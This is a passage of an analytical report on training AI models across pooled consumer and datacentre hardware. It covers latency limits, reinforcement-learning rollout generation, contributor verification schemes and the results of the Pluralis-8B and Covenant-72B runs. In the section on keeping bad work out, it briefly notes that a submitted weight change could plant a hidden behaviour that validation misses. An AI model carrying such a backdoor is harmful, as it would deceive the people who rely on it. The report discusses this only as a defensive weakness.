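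If a step can't be made shorter than that, the run takes 136 days however many devices join. It would take 157 days at 58 seconds per step, the average over all 40 days of the Pluralis-8B run.

At its usual speed of 170,000 tokens per second, the pool needed 49 seconds to process a batch of 8.4 million tokens. More devices in every stage would have shortened this, so 50 seconds is not a fixed minimum. But each sample would still have had to take the same path through every stage of the pipeline and back.

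On home devices, this path can be very long. For a trillion-parameter model split into 330 stages, the 18 seconds of network delay per sample add up to 50 days over 235,000 updates. A body stage of Pluralis-8B typically needed 0.28 seconds per pass. At that speed, the forward and backward passes through 330 stages would add another three minutes per sample, bringing the whole run to about 550 days. This estimate assumes that each update waits for all the samples in its batch.

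A datacentre avoids most of this time because its chips can share the arithmetic inside each layer, so a sample moves through the model much faster. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 how large a three-month run could get with the hardware of the time. Beyond about 2e28 FLOP, moving data takes longer than the arithmetic and the chips become inefficient. The absolute limit, the "latency wall", is at about 2e31 FLOP. It follows from the time available for each update:

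N ≤ (training time × batch size) ÷ (80 × layers × delay)

N is again the number of parameters. The 80 is the product of 20 training tokens per parameter and four unavoidable exchanges per layer in each step. With a delay of 9 microseconds, 120 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters. Epoch AI considers faster growth in batch size the most promising way around both limits. Under the rule from Zhang and colleagues, efficiency would start to fall at around 3e30 FLOP instead of 2e28.

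These limits are 40 times and 40,000 times the 5e26 yardstick. A pool reaches its limit at far less compute. The median delay of Pluralis-8B's contributors is 28 milliseconds, about 3,000 times the figure Epoch AI assumed for a datacentre. Devices in a pipeline exchange data less often than chips that share a layer, but the 550-day estimate shows that this doesn't make up for slow links and slow cards.

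### Coordination takes longer

Devices also have to find each other, agree on who takes part in an exchange and bring newcomers up to date. Agora's shared directory runs on the training machines themselves, so a lookup may have to pass through a contributor's slow connection. This made lookups roughly ten times slower when Pluralis opened the run to the public. The directory had twice as many machines but handled about 20% fewer reads and 60% fewer writes per minute.

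Rounds of weight averaging in the body stages took up to eight times as long as before. Each contributor had to send about 1,450 megabits, which should have taken well under one training step, yet many machines hit the 150-second limit. Avraham and colleagues suspect broken connections, departing machines, irregular delays and problems downloading the results. Slow uploads don't explain the delays well, because the pieces usually arrived in quick enough succession.

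Since averaging runs in the background, a slow round doesn't stop the graphics cards. But machines that miss a round harm training, because their weights drift further from the rest. To test how much of this drift a run can tolerate, Avraham and colleagues deliberately disrupted the averaging of a 1-billion-parameter model with 16 workers per stage. Progress slowed sharply while fewer than about 85% of the expected workers completed each round, and recovered once the faulty machines were gone.

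The 85% figure is a rough guide from one small experiment that mixed several kinds of failure. In the Pluralis-8B run itself, the stage the researchers examined most closely usually did better, and the machines that computed the averages typically received 99% to 100% of the expected values in a round. Agora also makes a worker leave if it fails in two out of three consecutive rounds.

Even with good participation, the copies of a stage drifted apart noticeably. Agora averages 5% of the weights every 20 steps, so each weight is averaged only once every 400 steps. The copies differed from each other by slightly more than their average moved between snapshots taken 500 steps apart. Avraham and colleagues infer that more frequent averaging might help, though it would increase traffic.

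Drift was also why Pluralis left the tail stage at 16 copies, even though that stage slowed the whole pipeline. The company based this decision on judgement rather than a test.

Machines also lose time when they join. A contributor's downloaded weights are usually out of date, so for 400 steps the machine only receives averages. For another 100, it processes samples that don't count towards the batch. At 50 seconds per step, catching up takes about seven hours, or 29% of the time of a machine that stays for only a day. Contributors joined 669 times, counting returns, so catching up may have taken around 9% of all their machine time.

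This run doesn't clearly show how coordination overhead grows with pool size. Contributors lengthened the search for averaging partners by more than the increase from 8 to 16 workers in the tail did, which suggests that poor connections mattered more than the number of workers. But Pluralis admitted only about 60 contributors at a time, so its run provides little evidence about stages with hundreds of copies.

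### Fewer replicas, longer pipelines

An operator with a million devices can limit drift by forming fewer replicas. With 1,000 replicas, each has 1,000 devices. But if each of those devices holds a different stage, a sample has to pass through all 1,000. The table uses Epoch AI's rule for the replica penalty and counts two round trips per stage, at Pluralis-8B's median delay of 28 milliseconds.

| Replicas | Devices per replica | Compute penalty | Network delay per sample |
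|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.0 | 6 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.8 | 56 seconds |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 9 minutes |

With 1,000 replicas, the delays alone would add up to 152 days over 235,000 updates if each one waits for its samples. The exact penalties are guesses, because all three replica counts are far outside the range that Charles and colleagues tested.

Long pipelines are also fragile. If each replica spanned 1,000 devices and each device had a 0.1% chance of failing during a round, 63% of the replicas would lose at least one device. To keep 85% of the replicas intact, the chance of failure would have to be below about 1 in 6,000. Agora avoids fixed chains of devices by letting a sample use any available copy of each stage. This helps with failures but doesn't shorten the route or reduce the number of copies.

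The square-cube law makes communication easier as models grow, and a given delay matters less when each pass takes longer. But Avraham and colleagues note that the number of copies that can train together is limited at any model size, and that each added stage lengthens the route. Splitting a model of fixed size into more stages also leaves less computation in each, which makes the delays harder to hide.

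Regrouping the devices can't overcome the limit on batch size either. Each sample occupies only one device in its pipeline at a time, so keeping a million devices busy requires at least a million samples in progress at once. At 4,096 tokens per sample, that is 4.1 billion tokens, 65 times DeepSeek-V3's largest batch.

If the operator kept to batches of 63 million tokens and waited for each one to finish, at most 15,400 devices could work at once. The machines in Pluralis-8B's body stages averaged roughly 7.5e13 useful FLOP/s each. At that speed, that many devices would deliver about 2% of what the yardstick requires for a 100-day run. Cutting the samples into shorter pieces would occupy more devices, but each would have less to compute between transfers.

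The remaining option is to let a stage update its weights while other samples are still on their way, as Agora already does. With a million samples in circulation and 15,400 per update, the weights would change about 65 times between when a sample enters the pipeline and when its last gradient comes back. When Ramasinghe and colleagues adapted an existing model over slow links, they considered even gradients that arrived 20 to 25 steps late too old to apply directly.

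## Using consumer devices to generate reinforcement-learning data

Pretraining is hard to spread over many homes because every update depends on signals and weights that the devices must exchange. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining, the model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores each one, and the optimizer makes the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is a large part of this work and requires far less exchange than pretraining. Each device needs only a copy of the model and the problem, so a thousand devices can generate attempts without contacting each other.

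GRPO, the method used in most of the runs below, compares attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a maths problem and four reach the right answer. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58. The update shifts probability from the wrong attempts to the right ones. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

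A finished attempt of 4,000 tokens takes up only 16 kilobytes at 4 bytes per token, so a 60 Mbit/s line uploads it in two milliseconds. By comparison, the uncompressed activations passed between each pair of stages in Pluralis-8B came to 42 MB for a sample of similar length. Generation also needs much less memory than training, because a card has to hold only the weights and some attention data for each attempt in progress. The weights take 2 bytes each, while training needs 16 bytes per weight.

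### One round of INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect used this division of labour in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. The run started from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, and used 285,000 maths and coding tasks that a program can mark. A small trusted cluster updated the model while outside contributors generated attempts at the tasks (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*).

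1. The cluster publishes new weights through relay servers. The 62 GB took 14 minutes on average to reach the contributors, or about 590 Mbit/s.
2. Each contributor's machine looks up which round still needs attempts, writes some and scores them. The first file arrived about ten minutes after the broadcast ended.
3. Validators check a random selection of the files, usually within a minute.
4. Once 4,096 valid attempts are in (16 each at 256 problems), the cluster makes eight updates with 512 attempts each. This took about 22 minutes.

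While the cluster trains on one set of attempts, contributors generate the next set with weights that are two or more rounds old. With target lengths of up to 4,000 tokens, a full set was ready 22 minutes after a broadcast, so the cluster rarely waited.

Old weights do less harm here than in pretraining. An attempt made with old weights can still be graded right or wrong, and the cluster computes the gradient with recent weights. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, attempts up to four rounds old gave the same rewards as fresh ones. *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found little change in quality when attempts could be up to six steps old, but a limit of 11 steps could make training unstable. Slow devices therefore have more time to return attempts than in pretraining, but that time is still limited.

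The gains from two weeks of experiments were small. INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8 on the 2024 AIME maths competition and 67.8 on a coding test, compared with 76.6 and 66.1 for QwQ-32B. The 2025 AIME score barely changed, and the instruction-following score fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues explain that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. The run is good evidence that the loop works, but we can infer little from it about how much a pool can improve a model.

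INTELLECT-2 is also weak evidence about home computers. Jaghouar and colleagues state that consumer cards can generate attempts, but the contributors included full H100 servers. In December 2025, Epoch AI called INTELLECT-2 the largest decentralised reinforcement-learning run to date, with more than 800 nodes. By then Prime Intellect had trained the successor centrally. According to *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the company used up to 512 H200 datacentre chips to train a 106-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, again starting from someone else's base model. Epoch AI expects INTELLECT-2's success to lead to larger decentralised runs. It is equally possible that even a company with a working pool prefers a cluster when it can get one.

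### Catching false results

A contributor who is paid per attempt can cheat by running a smaller model, stopping early or choosing easy problems. INTELLECT-2's main defence was TOPLOC, which stores a fingerprint of the model's internal results every 32 tokens. A validator runs the finished text through the correct model and compares fingerprints. Generating text takes one pass through the model per token, but a validator can process the whole text at once, so checking is up to 100 times faster. Making the fingerprints slows generation by only about 1%.

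Someone could still write the text with a small model and then fingerprint it with the correct one. Validators therefore also check the probability that the correct model assigns to each token, because text from another model contains too many improbable tokens. If an attempt ends before the maximum length, the model must have assigned a probability of at least 10% to stopping there. Contributors can't choose their problems, because a formula derives them from the machine's address, the round and the number of earlier submissions. Prime Intellect penalised and expelled machines that failed a check.

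The scores are a weaker point because contributors' machines calculated them, and the only check Jaghouar and colleagues describe is that reported rewards lie within set bounds. An operator can recalculate a maths score with little computation, but has to run code again to check it. Contributors also have to run code the model has written. Jaghouar and colleagues consider their method of isolating this code sufficient for simple programming puzzles, but not for tasks that need access to files, which excludes much of the work that coding agents now train on. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the software company Cursor trained its coding model in a close imitation of its real product.

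### Fitting the model and delivering new weights

Each group of cards that generates attempts must hold the whole model. At 16 bits per weight, 32 billion parameters take up 64 GB, so a group needs at least three 24 GB cards. At 4 bits the model would fit on one card, but TOPLOC is designed to reject quantised copies. An operator could make the 4-bit version the official one, but the attempts would then come from a slightly different model than the one being trained.

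Mixture-of-experts models also need all their weights in memory, because the router may select any expert. Even at 8 bits per weight, a model of DeepSeek-V3's size takes up 671 GB, which requires at least 21 cards with 32 GB each. A pipeline of home computers could hold it, and Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect used such pipelines in SYNTHETIC-2, a project that generated training data. But a model generates one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every stage of the pipeline before work on the next token can start. If each of 21 hops takes 14 milliseconds (half the median delay of Pluralis-8B's contributors), the network alone adds about 20 minutes to a 4,000-token attempt. The cards can work on other attempts in the meantime, but each attempt needs memory for its attention data.

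New weights also have to reach every device regularly. Song and colleagues give a rule for how fast a pool must generate to keep the cluster busy:

attempts per minute ≥ κR ÷ (κT − B)

R is the number of attempts per training step, T the minutes per step, B the minutes per broadcast, and κ the number of steps between broadcasts. With INTELLECT-2's figures (treating a round as one step), R is 4,096, T is 22 and B is 14. If the cluster publishes weights after every step, the pool needs to generate 512 attempts per minute. Publishing after every second step reduces this to 273, but the attempts then come from older weights. If broadcasts took no time, 186 attempts per minute would be enough.

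The cluster can make the broadcast much smaller by keeping the precise weights and sending only the 16-bit values that have changed. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of a model's 16-bit weights stay the same from one update to the next. Reinforcement learning typically changes each weight by only around 0.000003 per update. Near 0.01, neighbouring 16-bit values are about 0.00006 apart, so a weight in the middle of its rounding interval needs about ten updates in the same direction before its 16-bit value changes.

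Miahi and Belilovsky used this method on grail, a platform for reinforcement learning over the public internet. For a 7-billion-parameter model, each upload averaged 108 MB instead of 14 GB, and the receivers' weights matched the cluster's exactly. Up to 2% of the weights change over eight updates, the number in a round of INTELLECT-2. If the reduction holds at 32 billion parameters, a broadcast would be roughly 1 GB and take 16 seconds at 500 Mbit/s. A device that joins late still has to download the full model.

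Small updates also make it practical for contributors to pass weights to each other, as they do in ECHO-2, so that the cluster doesn't have to send them to everyone. At a home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s, forwarding 62 GB would take 2.3 hours, longer than six rounds of INTELLECT-2, while forwarding 1 GB would take just over two minutes. Prime Intellect decided against direct transfers for INTELLECT-2 because they would have let contributors see each other's internet addresses.

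In *Sharing Is Caring* (2025), each participant trains a separate model and shares only the model's attempts, as ordinary text. Nobody has to distribute weights, but the pool produces many models, each limited by what one participant's hardware can train.

### Gaming cards in place of datacentre chips

In the clearest test on consumer hardware, Song and colleagues generated attempts on RTX 5090 gaming cards connected over a wide-area network and ran the updates on datacentre chips. With four A100 chips running the updates, training an 8-billion-parameter model to a given maths score cost 33% to 36% less than on eight A100s alone, based on rental prices of $0.35 an hour for a 5090 and $3.06 for an A100.

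They then trained QwQ-32B for 100 steps, using eight H100s to update the model and 76 RTX 5090s to generate its attempts. In the comparison run, which used Prime Intellect's software, ten H100s on a fast local network generated the attempts. Rewards changed similarly in both runs, and the costs were almost the same, at $1,826 with the RTX 5090s and $1,914 without them.

At the hourly prices given, both bills cover about 37 hours, so it took roughly 7.6 gaming cards to replace one H100. The attempts averaged about 4,000 tokens, which implies around 1e13 useful FLOP/s per card if the pool generated few attempts beyond those it used. The machines in Pluralis-8B's body stages averaged about seven times as much. Generation leaves much of a card's arithmetic capacity idle because the card must read all the model's weights from memory for each new token. A card can use each read for many attempts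 if it works on them at once, but a card whose memory is nearly full of weights has little room for them.

Workers leaving caused little disruption. In a separate test with eight workers and no spare capacity, losing one reduced output by 12.5%, exactly that worker's share, and a replacement was running within four minutes. The loss was 16% if the worker was also forwarding weights at the time. However, conditions were orderly, with one type of card and no dishonest contributors. Song and colleagues checked only that results had the right format.

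### How much of a frontier run this could supply

A pool that only generates attempts can't supply more than the share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning, and there is little public evidence on that share. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that post-training and reinforcement learning alone drove 18 months of gains. That suggests the share is large but doesn't quantify it. *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026), a guide by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that one coding model used more compute for post-training than for pretraining. The guide is a weak source, and its claim doesn't extend to the largest models.

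*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments on how best to split a fixed budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. The upward trend is informative, but the model is far too small for the percentages to apply to frontier models.

The share of reinforcement-learning compute used for generation is also uncertain. Jaghouar and colleagues report that contributors used 4.5 times as much compute as the training cluster, or 82% of the total (elsewhere they give a ratio of about four). But generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes at least six. If the cluster trained on every attempt, generation would account for at most 25% of the operations. INTELLECT-2 discarded groups in which all attempts earned the same reward, but it would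 have had to discard more than nine attempts in ten to reach a ratio of 4.5. The reported ratio therefore probably reflects the machines' capacity rather than the useful operations they performed.

The table applies both figures to the 5e26 yardstick. The 50% row is a hypothetical even split between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

| Reinforcement learning's share of training compute | Pool supplies 25% of it | Pool supplies 82% of it |
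|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6e24 FLOP | 2e25 FLOP |
| 32% | 4e25 FLOP | 1.3e26 FLOP |
| 50% | 6e25 FLOP | 2e26 FLOP |

Even in the most favourable case, about 3e26 FLOP would have to come from other hardware. The pool might save a company more chip time than these figures imply, because generation uses chips inefficiently. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pretraining. Harder problems could also raise generation's share of compute, because more attempts fail and the cluster discards more of them. A later section covers whether generated attempts count towards legal compute thresholds.

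An operator can skip pretraining by starting from a model that someone else has released, as Prime Intellect did both times. The quality of that model limits what the pool can achieve. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only 1.6% of the time, so nearly all the generated text is useless for training. In the experiments with small models, more reinforcement learning didn't make up for a weak start when the total budget was small. Rush likewise reports that Composer 2 gained more from reinforcement learning when its pretraining loss was lower. A pool that generates attempts can improve a strong pretrained model, but someone still has to train that model first.

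## What the largest pooled runs achieved

Pools have also pretrained models several times, though on a small scale. The table lists the main runs. "Computed" marks training compute calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens, and "self-reported" marks the operator's own measurement. A dash means that neither Epoch AI nor the papers on Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B give the figure.

| Run and operator | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Hardware | Who could join |
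|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6e22 FLOP (computed) | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups | Approved participants |
| Consilience 40B, Nous Research | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9e23 FLOP (computed) | – | Approved participants |
| Node0, Pluralis Research | 2025 | 7.5 billion | – | – | – | Volunteers |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | 2025–2026 | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8e23 FLOP (computed) | At least eight B200s per participant | Anyone with that hardware |
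| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis Research | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.08e22 FLOP (self-reported) | About 60 contributed machines at a time, plus 44 of the operator's | Anyone whose machine met the requirements |

The computed values rely on parameter and token counts that also come from the operators. For Pluralis-8B, the same rule gives 2.6e22 FLOP, a sixth less than Avraham and colleagues report. Most of the difference may be the arithmetic inside attention, which the rule leaves out and would add about 0.4e22 FLOP for this model.

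The Consilience entry is the least certain. Lidin and colleagues, who tested a checkpoint from its first run, describe the training as ongoing. Epoch AI's range for the largest pooled runs up to late 2025 has an upper end of 6e23 FLOP, twice the computed value. Node0, Pluralis's previous run, is presumably the 7.5-billion-parameter model that Epoch AI says the company trained through a volunteer network.

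0G Labs (2026), which runs a blockchain for AI agents, claims to have trained a bigger model than any of these. In a press release the week Covenant-72B made headlines, it announced that it had trained DiLoCoX-107B in July 2025 over 1 Gbit/s connections. It bases its claim to the record on parameter count, but compute also depends on the number of training tokens. Training a 107-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens, for example, would take 6.4e20 FLOP, about a hundredth of INTELLECT-1's total. 0G Labs has since begun to retrain the model publicly and promises to release the weights and benchmark results, which would make the claim much easier to judge.

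### Datacentre servers and consumer cards

Covenant-72B is the largest run in the table, at about 0.1% of the 5e26 yardstick. Pluralis-8B reached 0.006%. The four runs with known totals add up to less than 0.2%.

Covenant-72B used about 16 times as much compute as Pluralis-8B, but it provides almost no evidence about what consumer devices can do, because it pooled datacentre servers with different owners. Lidin and colleagues expected every participant to bring at least eight B200s, which is a complete server, and some brought more. Each participant held a full replica of the model, so no one had to send activations between participants. Pluralis-8B is better evidence about graphics cards that a person might own, and it used the least compute of the four runs.

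The gap between participants is even wider than the gap between the totals. Covenant-72B took 6,190 rounds. If each lasted the reported 21 minutes, the run took about 91 days:

4.8e23 FLOP ÷ 91 days ≈ 6.1e16 useful FLOP/s

An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each Covenant round, so each supplied about 3.6e15 useful FLOP/s on average. The whole Pluralis-8B pool, including the operator's machines, averaged 8.9e15 over its 40 days, about as much as two and a half Covenant participants.

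This calculation conflicts with a figure from Epoch AI, which put the effective throughput of Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, at 9e17 FLOP/s in December 2025. At that speed, the run would have taken six days. The training rounds alone, at 20 minutes each, add up to 86 days, so 9e17 can't be the useful speed of this run. Reaching the yardstick would take 5.8e19 useful FLOP/s for 100 days, roughly 950 times what Covenant-72B sustained and 6,500 times what Pluralis-8B did.

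### Pluralis-8B as a whole

The run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026. For the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps, Pluralis used only its own machines, eight per stage. It then opened the five body stages to the public, with a limit of 60 contributed machines at a time. Contributors filled all 60 places within two days and kept them filled for the remaining five weeks.

The often-quoted total of 330 machines, which belonged to 176 people or organisations, counts every machine that took part at any point. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. With about 61 machines online over 34 days, the average stay was about three days.

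Avraham and colleagues write that demand far exceeded capacity. They counted 3.3 million requests to join, of which the admission server rejected 99.98%, but the number of requests mostly reflects software that kept retrying. The requests came from 612 internet addresses, and 208 of them got in at least once. Only tens were active on a typical day. Addresses that got in waited a median of 5.8 hours, while those that never did gave up after a median of 8 minutes. Interest clearly exceeded the 60 places available, but only hundreds of parties tried to join.

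Once the run had settled, it processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Utilisation was 24% during the run's fastest period, with most of the unused capacity in the body stages. To compare this with a datacentre, Avraham and colleagues divide the tokens processed by the operations the cards could have performed at their rated peak. By this measure, Pluralis-8B processed 4.2 tokens per trillion operations, 63% of the figure for Llama 3.1 8B, a similar model, on a cluster of H100s.

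That is a good result for machines scattered across the internet. At the cluster's efficiency, one H100 would process about 6,600 tokens per second, so 26 H100s, a little over three servers, would have matched the entire pool's throughput.

The 63% figure measures the relative speed at which the two systems process text, not how much their models learn from it. To compare learning, Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model on the same data in a dedicated cluster of identical machines with reliable connections. Its loss was only slightly lower than Pluralis-8B's, which suggests that uneven hardware, missed exchanges and departing machines did little harm.

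But the reference model also used compression between stages and sparse averaging of weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much either one hurt training. Comparison with a conventional model trained on the same text would have shown the full effect of training over the internet. The reference run also stopped after 27,000 steps, so there is nothing to compare with the last 55% of the public run. That part includes the worst disturbance, around step 40,000, when many contributors left at once and the loss took a few thousand steps to recover.

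The final loss of 2.41 is hard to interpret by itself. Pluralis had set the learning rate (the size of each update) to fall over 154,900 steps, enough for one pass through all 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The run ended after 60,000 steps, when the rate was still about 63% of its peak. Developers normally bring it close to zero by the end because this lowers the loss, so the same system could probably have produced a better model from 500 billion tokens with a shorter schedule. The run's statistical efficiency and effective compute are therefore unknown.

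### How much came from contributors

The operator's machines did a large part of the work. After the opening, Pluralis kept 8 machines in the head stage, 16 in the tail and 4 in each body stage, or 44 in total. The stage measurements put the rated peak of the head and tail at 12,091 TFLOP/s for 24 machines, which comes to 504 each. This is exactly the rating of an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. If Pluralis used the same card in the body stages, the contributors' share follows:

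operator's body machines: 20 × 504 ≈ 10,080 TFLOP/s

contributors: 27,658 − 10,080 ≈ 17,600 TFLOP/s

share of the pool: 17,600 ÷ 39,749 ≈ 44%

Contributors' share of the useful work was smaller because the body stages had lower utilisation. Multiplying each stage's rated peak by its utilisation shows that the body stages did about 56% of the useful operations. If contributors did a share of the body stages' work proportional to their rated peak, they supplied about 35% of the total. The real figure may be lower, since Pluralis's machines had datacentre connections. Allowing for the first 5,000 steps, contributors supplied around 1e22 FLOP over the whole run, a fifty-thousandth of the yardstick.

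Another 18 to 20 of the operator's machines could have done the same work if they had run at the utilisation of the head and tail. Pluralis withdrew 20 machines from the body stages when it opened them to contributors, so about three contributed machines replaced each one. The ratio is this high partly because Pluralis deliberately kept more capacity in those stages than it needed. The run shows that strangers' machines can take over a large part of pretraining, but not that they made it faster than the operator could have alone.

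Many of these machines may also not have been home computers. Of the 330 machines, 55% had RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards, 22% had an L40S, a datacentre card that Pluralis admitted because it resembles a workstation card, and the rest had workstation cards. Between late May and late June, gaming cards fell from about half of the machines online to 40%, and the L40S became the most common single model, at 35%. The contributors' average rated peak was just under 300 TFLOP/s, well below the L40S's 362, so gaming cards probably supplied a smaller share of the compute than of the machines.

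The median machine's 504 GB of main memory also suggests servers or workstations. The median download speed was 703 Mbit/s. Many contributors may have rented servers or run small data centres, but nobody seems to have asked them, and the figures don't show whether a machine was a rented server or a well-equipped personal workstation.

The bandwidth requirements alone would have excluded many homes. Avraham and colleagues estimated that a contributor might need to send and receive up to 186 Mbit/s when averaging weights at 32 bits each, or 113 Mbit/s at 16 bits. Both are well above the typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s. In their tests, weight exchanges failed more often at 50 and 100 Mbit/s than at 200. The bandwidth estimates are conservative, and a run with smaller exchanges could accept slower connections, but Pluralis-8B didn't test whether such a run would work.

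### Machines that come and go

New contributors spent their first 500 steps catching up. Pluralis saved the weights only every 500 steps, and mixing an old copy into the average would have set back the stage's training. Any machine whose copy was more than three steps old therefore had to catch up this way. The machine replaced all its weights with current averages in the first 400 steps, then refreshed AdamW's running averages in the last 100.

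At 50 seconds per step, this took 6.9 hours, which gives the earlier estimate of about 9% of the contributors' machine time:

669 arrivals × 6.9 hours ≈ 4,600 machine-hours

61 machines × 34 days × 24 hours ≈ 50,000 machine-hours

At the run's average of 58 seconds per step, the share would be 11%. Both figures are upper estimates because some machines left before finishing.

The seven-hour catch-up was tolerable because machines stayed for three days on average. A gaming PC that joins only while its owner sleeps would be online for perhaps ten hours and spend seven of them catching up. It would have to catch up again the next night because its weights would be out of date. Pluralis's own machines avoided the catch-up by copying current weights directly from another machine in the same stage. Pluralis didn't let contributors do this because it would have put too much load on the machines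 being copied from. A future operator could shorten the catch-up by saving weights more often.

The procedure prevented damage. Avraham and colleagues saw no significant jumps in the loss when newcomers became full participants. It also served as a trial period, since a machine that failed two of three consecutive exchanges had to leave before it could affect the model. However, stages with newcomers reached their batch target more slowly, because the samples that newcomers processed while catching up didn't count towards it. By the end, the step counters of the most and least advanced stages differed by 540, or 0.9% of the run, which hardly matters for training.

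Changing membership caused different problems for Covenant-72B. The design allowed 20 participants per round, but the average was 16.9, so batches were smaller and the run needed about 18% more rounds to reach the same number of tokens than it would have with all 20. Halfway through, Covenant AI had to stop lowering the learning rate for 13,500 steps because participation had been too low for the original schedule. The operator of a pool has to guess how long training will take when planning this schedule, while a company that rents a cluster knows in advance.

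### Keeping bad work out

An operator also has to deal with contributors who are incompetent or malicious. Pluralis relied mainly on controlling who could enter:

1. The admission server checked each machine's hardware and connection, whether other machines could reach it, and whether it ran an unmodified copy of the software.
2. The machine waited in a queue and downloaded its weights in the meantime. The server let machines in gradually because every arrival forced the shared directory to reorganise.
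3. The server issued a signed certificate containing the machine's identity, its public key and an expiry date.
4. Whenever two machines connected, each checked the other's certificate and made it prove that it held the matching private key. They could do this without contacting the server.

To expel someone, Pluralis only had to stop renewing the certificate. These steps establish who a contributor is and the state of their machine when it joined, but they don't test the work. None of the safeguards that Avraham and colleagues describe involves repeating a contributor's calculations to check the results. The software check is supposed to make this unnecessary, but contributors control their own computers, and a determined attacker might find a way around it. Repeating calculations would also be awkward because copies of a stage differ slightly, so even an honest result wouldn't exactly match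 a second machine's.

The second safeguard was to give contributors no critical role. Only Pluralis's machines acted as reducers, which collected everyone's weights, averaged them and sent the averages back. Each body stage had four reducers, and each handled a quarter of the weights being averaged. Losing a contributor in the middle of an exchange only removed one participant from the average, whereas losing a reducer would leave its quarter of the weights unaveraged on every machine in the stage.

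This worked well with 16 machines per stage, but the operator's hardware limits the size of the pool. A contributor sent about 1,450 megabits per exchange, or 363 to each reducer. Pluralis's machines had connections of around 1,200 Mbit/s, so a reducer could receive the weights of 16 machines in five seconds. With 500 machines it would need about 150 seconds, which is the time limit for the whole exchange. By this rough calculation, Pluralis would need to supply one reducer for about every 120 machines in a stage. That isn't prohibitive, but the operator would always have to supply some hardware unless contributors became reliable enough to do the averaging.

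Covenant AI took almost the opposite approach, letting anyone submit work and then judging the submissions. Its scoring system, Gauntlet, runs on the Bittensor blockchain and pays participants for useful contributions. In each round, participants upload their compressed weight changes, and a program called the validator selects which ones to use.

The main test is simple. The validator takes a small batch of text, measures the model's loss, applies one participant's changes and measures the loss again:

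score = loss before − loss after

Testing every participant on a lot of text would take too long, so the validator tests only some in each round and keeps a long-term ranking similar to those used for chess players. It also runs quick checks on every participant, such as whether they are still working from the current model.

A participant could skip the training and copy someone else's changes, which would also lower the loss. To catch this, Gauntlet assigns each participant particular training data and runs the test twice, once on that data and once on other text. Someone who trained on the assigned data should improve the model more on that data than on the other text. If the improvement is larger on the other text, the score is negative. Gauntlet also scales all accepted changes relative to their median size, so that nobody can dominate the average by submitting very large ones.

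On average, 24.4 participants submitted changes in each round, and Gauntlet used 16.9 of them. Nearly a third of the submissions had no effect on the model, and each represented 20 minutes of work on at least eight B200s. Some of this work was discarded for reasons other than distrust, because Covenant AI wanted slightly more participants than places so that someone could step in when others left. Lidin and colleagues also mention failed checks and poor-quality work, but they don't say how many submissions were rejected for each reason.

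Gauntlet is better than Pluralis's checks at detecting useless work, but it can miss a change that lowers the loss on ordinary text while also teaching the model a hidden behaviour that the test text never triggers. The test also requires a validator that can run the complete model. Covenant-72B met this requirement because every participant had a complete replica, but in Agora no contributor's machine holds more than one stage. A pool of small cards would have to combine the stages somewhere to run the same test, and it would have far more submissions to score.

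### How good the models are

Avraham and colleagues judge Pluralis-8B by its loss and report no benchmark scores. Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B alongside two earlier pooled models and two models of similar size trained in datacentres. The scores are the percentage of questions each model answered correctly without being shown worked examples.

| Test | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
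|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
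| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B is clearly the best of the pooled models. Against the datacentre models, it beats K2 on three of seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two. Its average of 69.6 is about the same as K2's 69.3 and below LLaMA-2-70B's 71.3.

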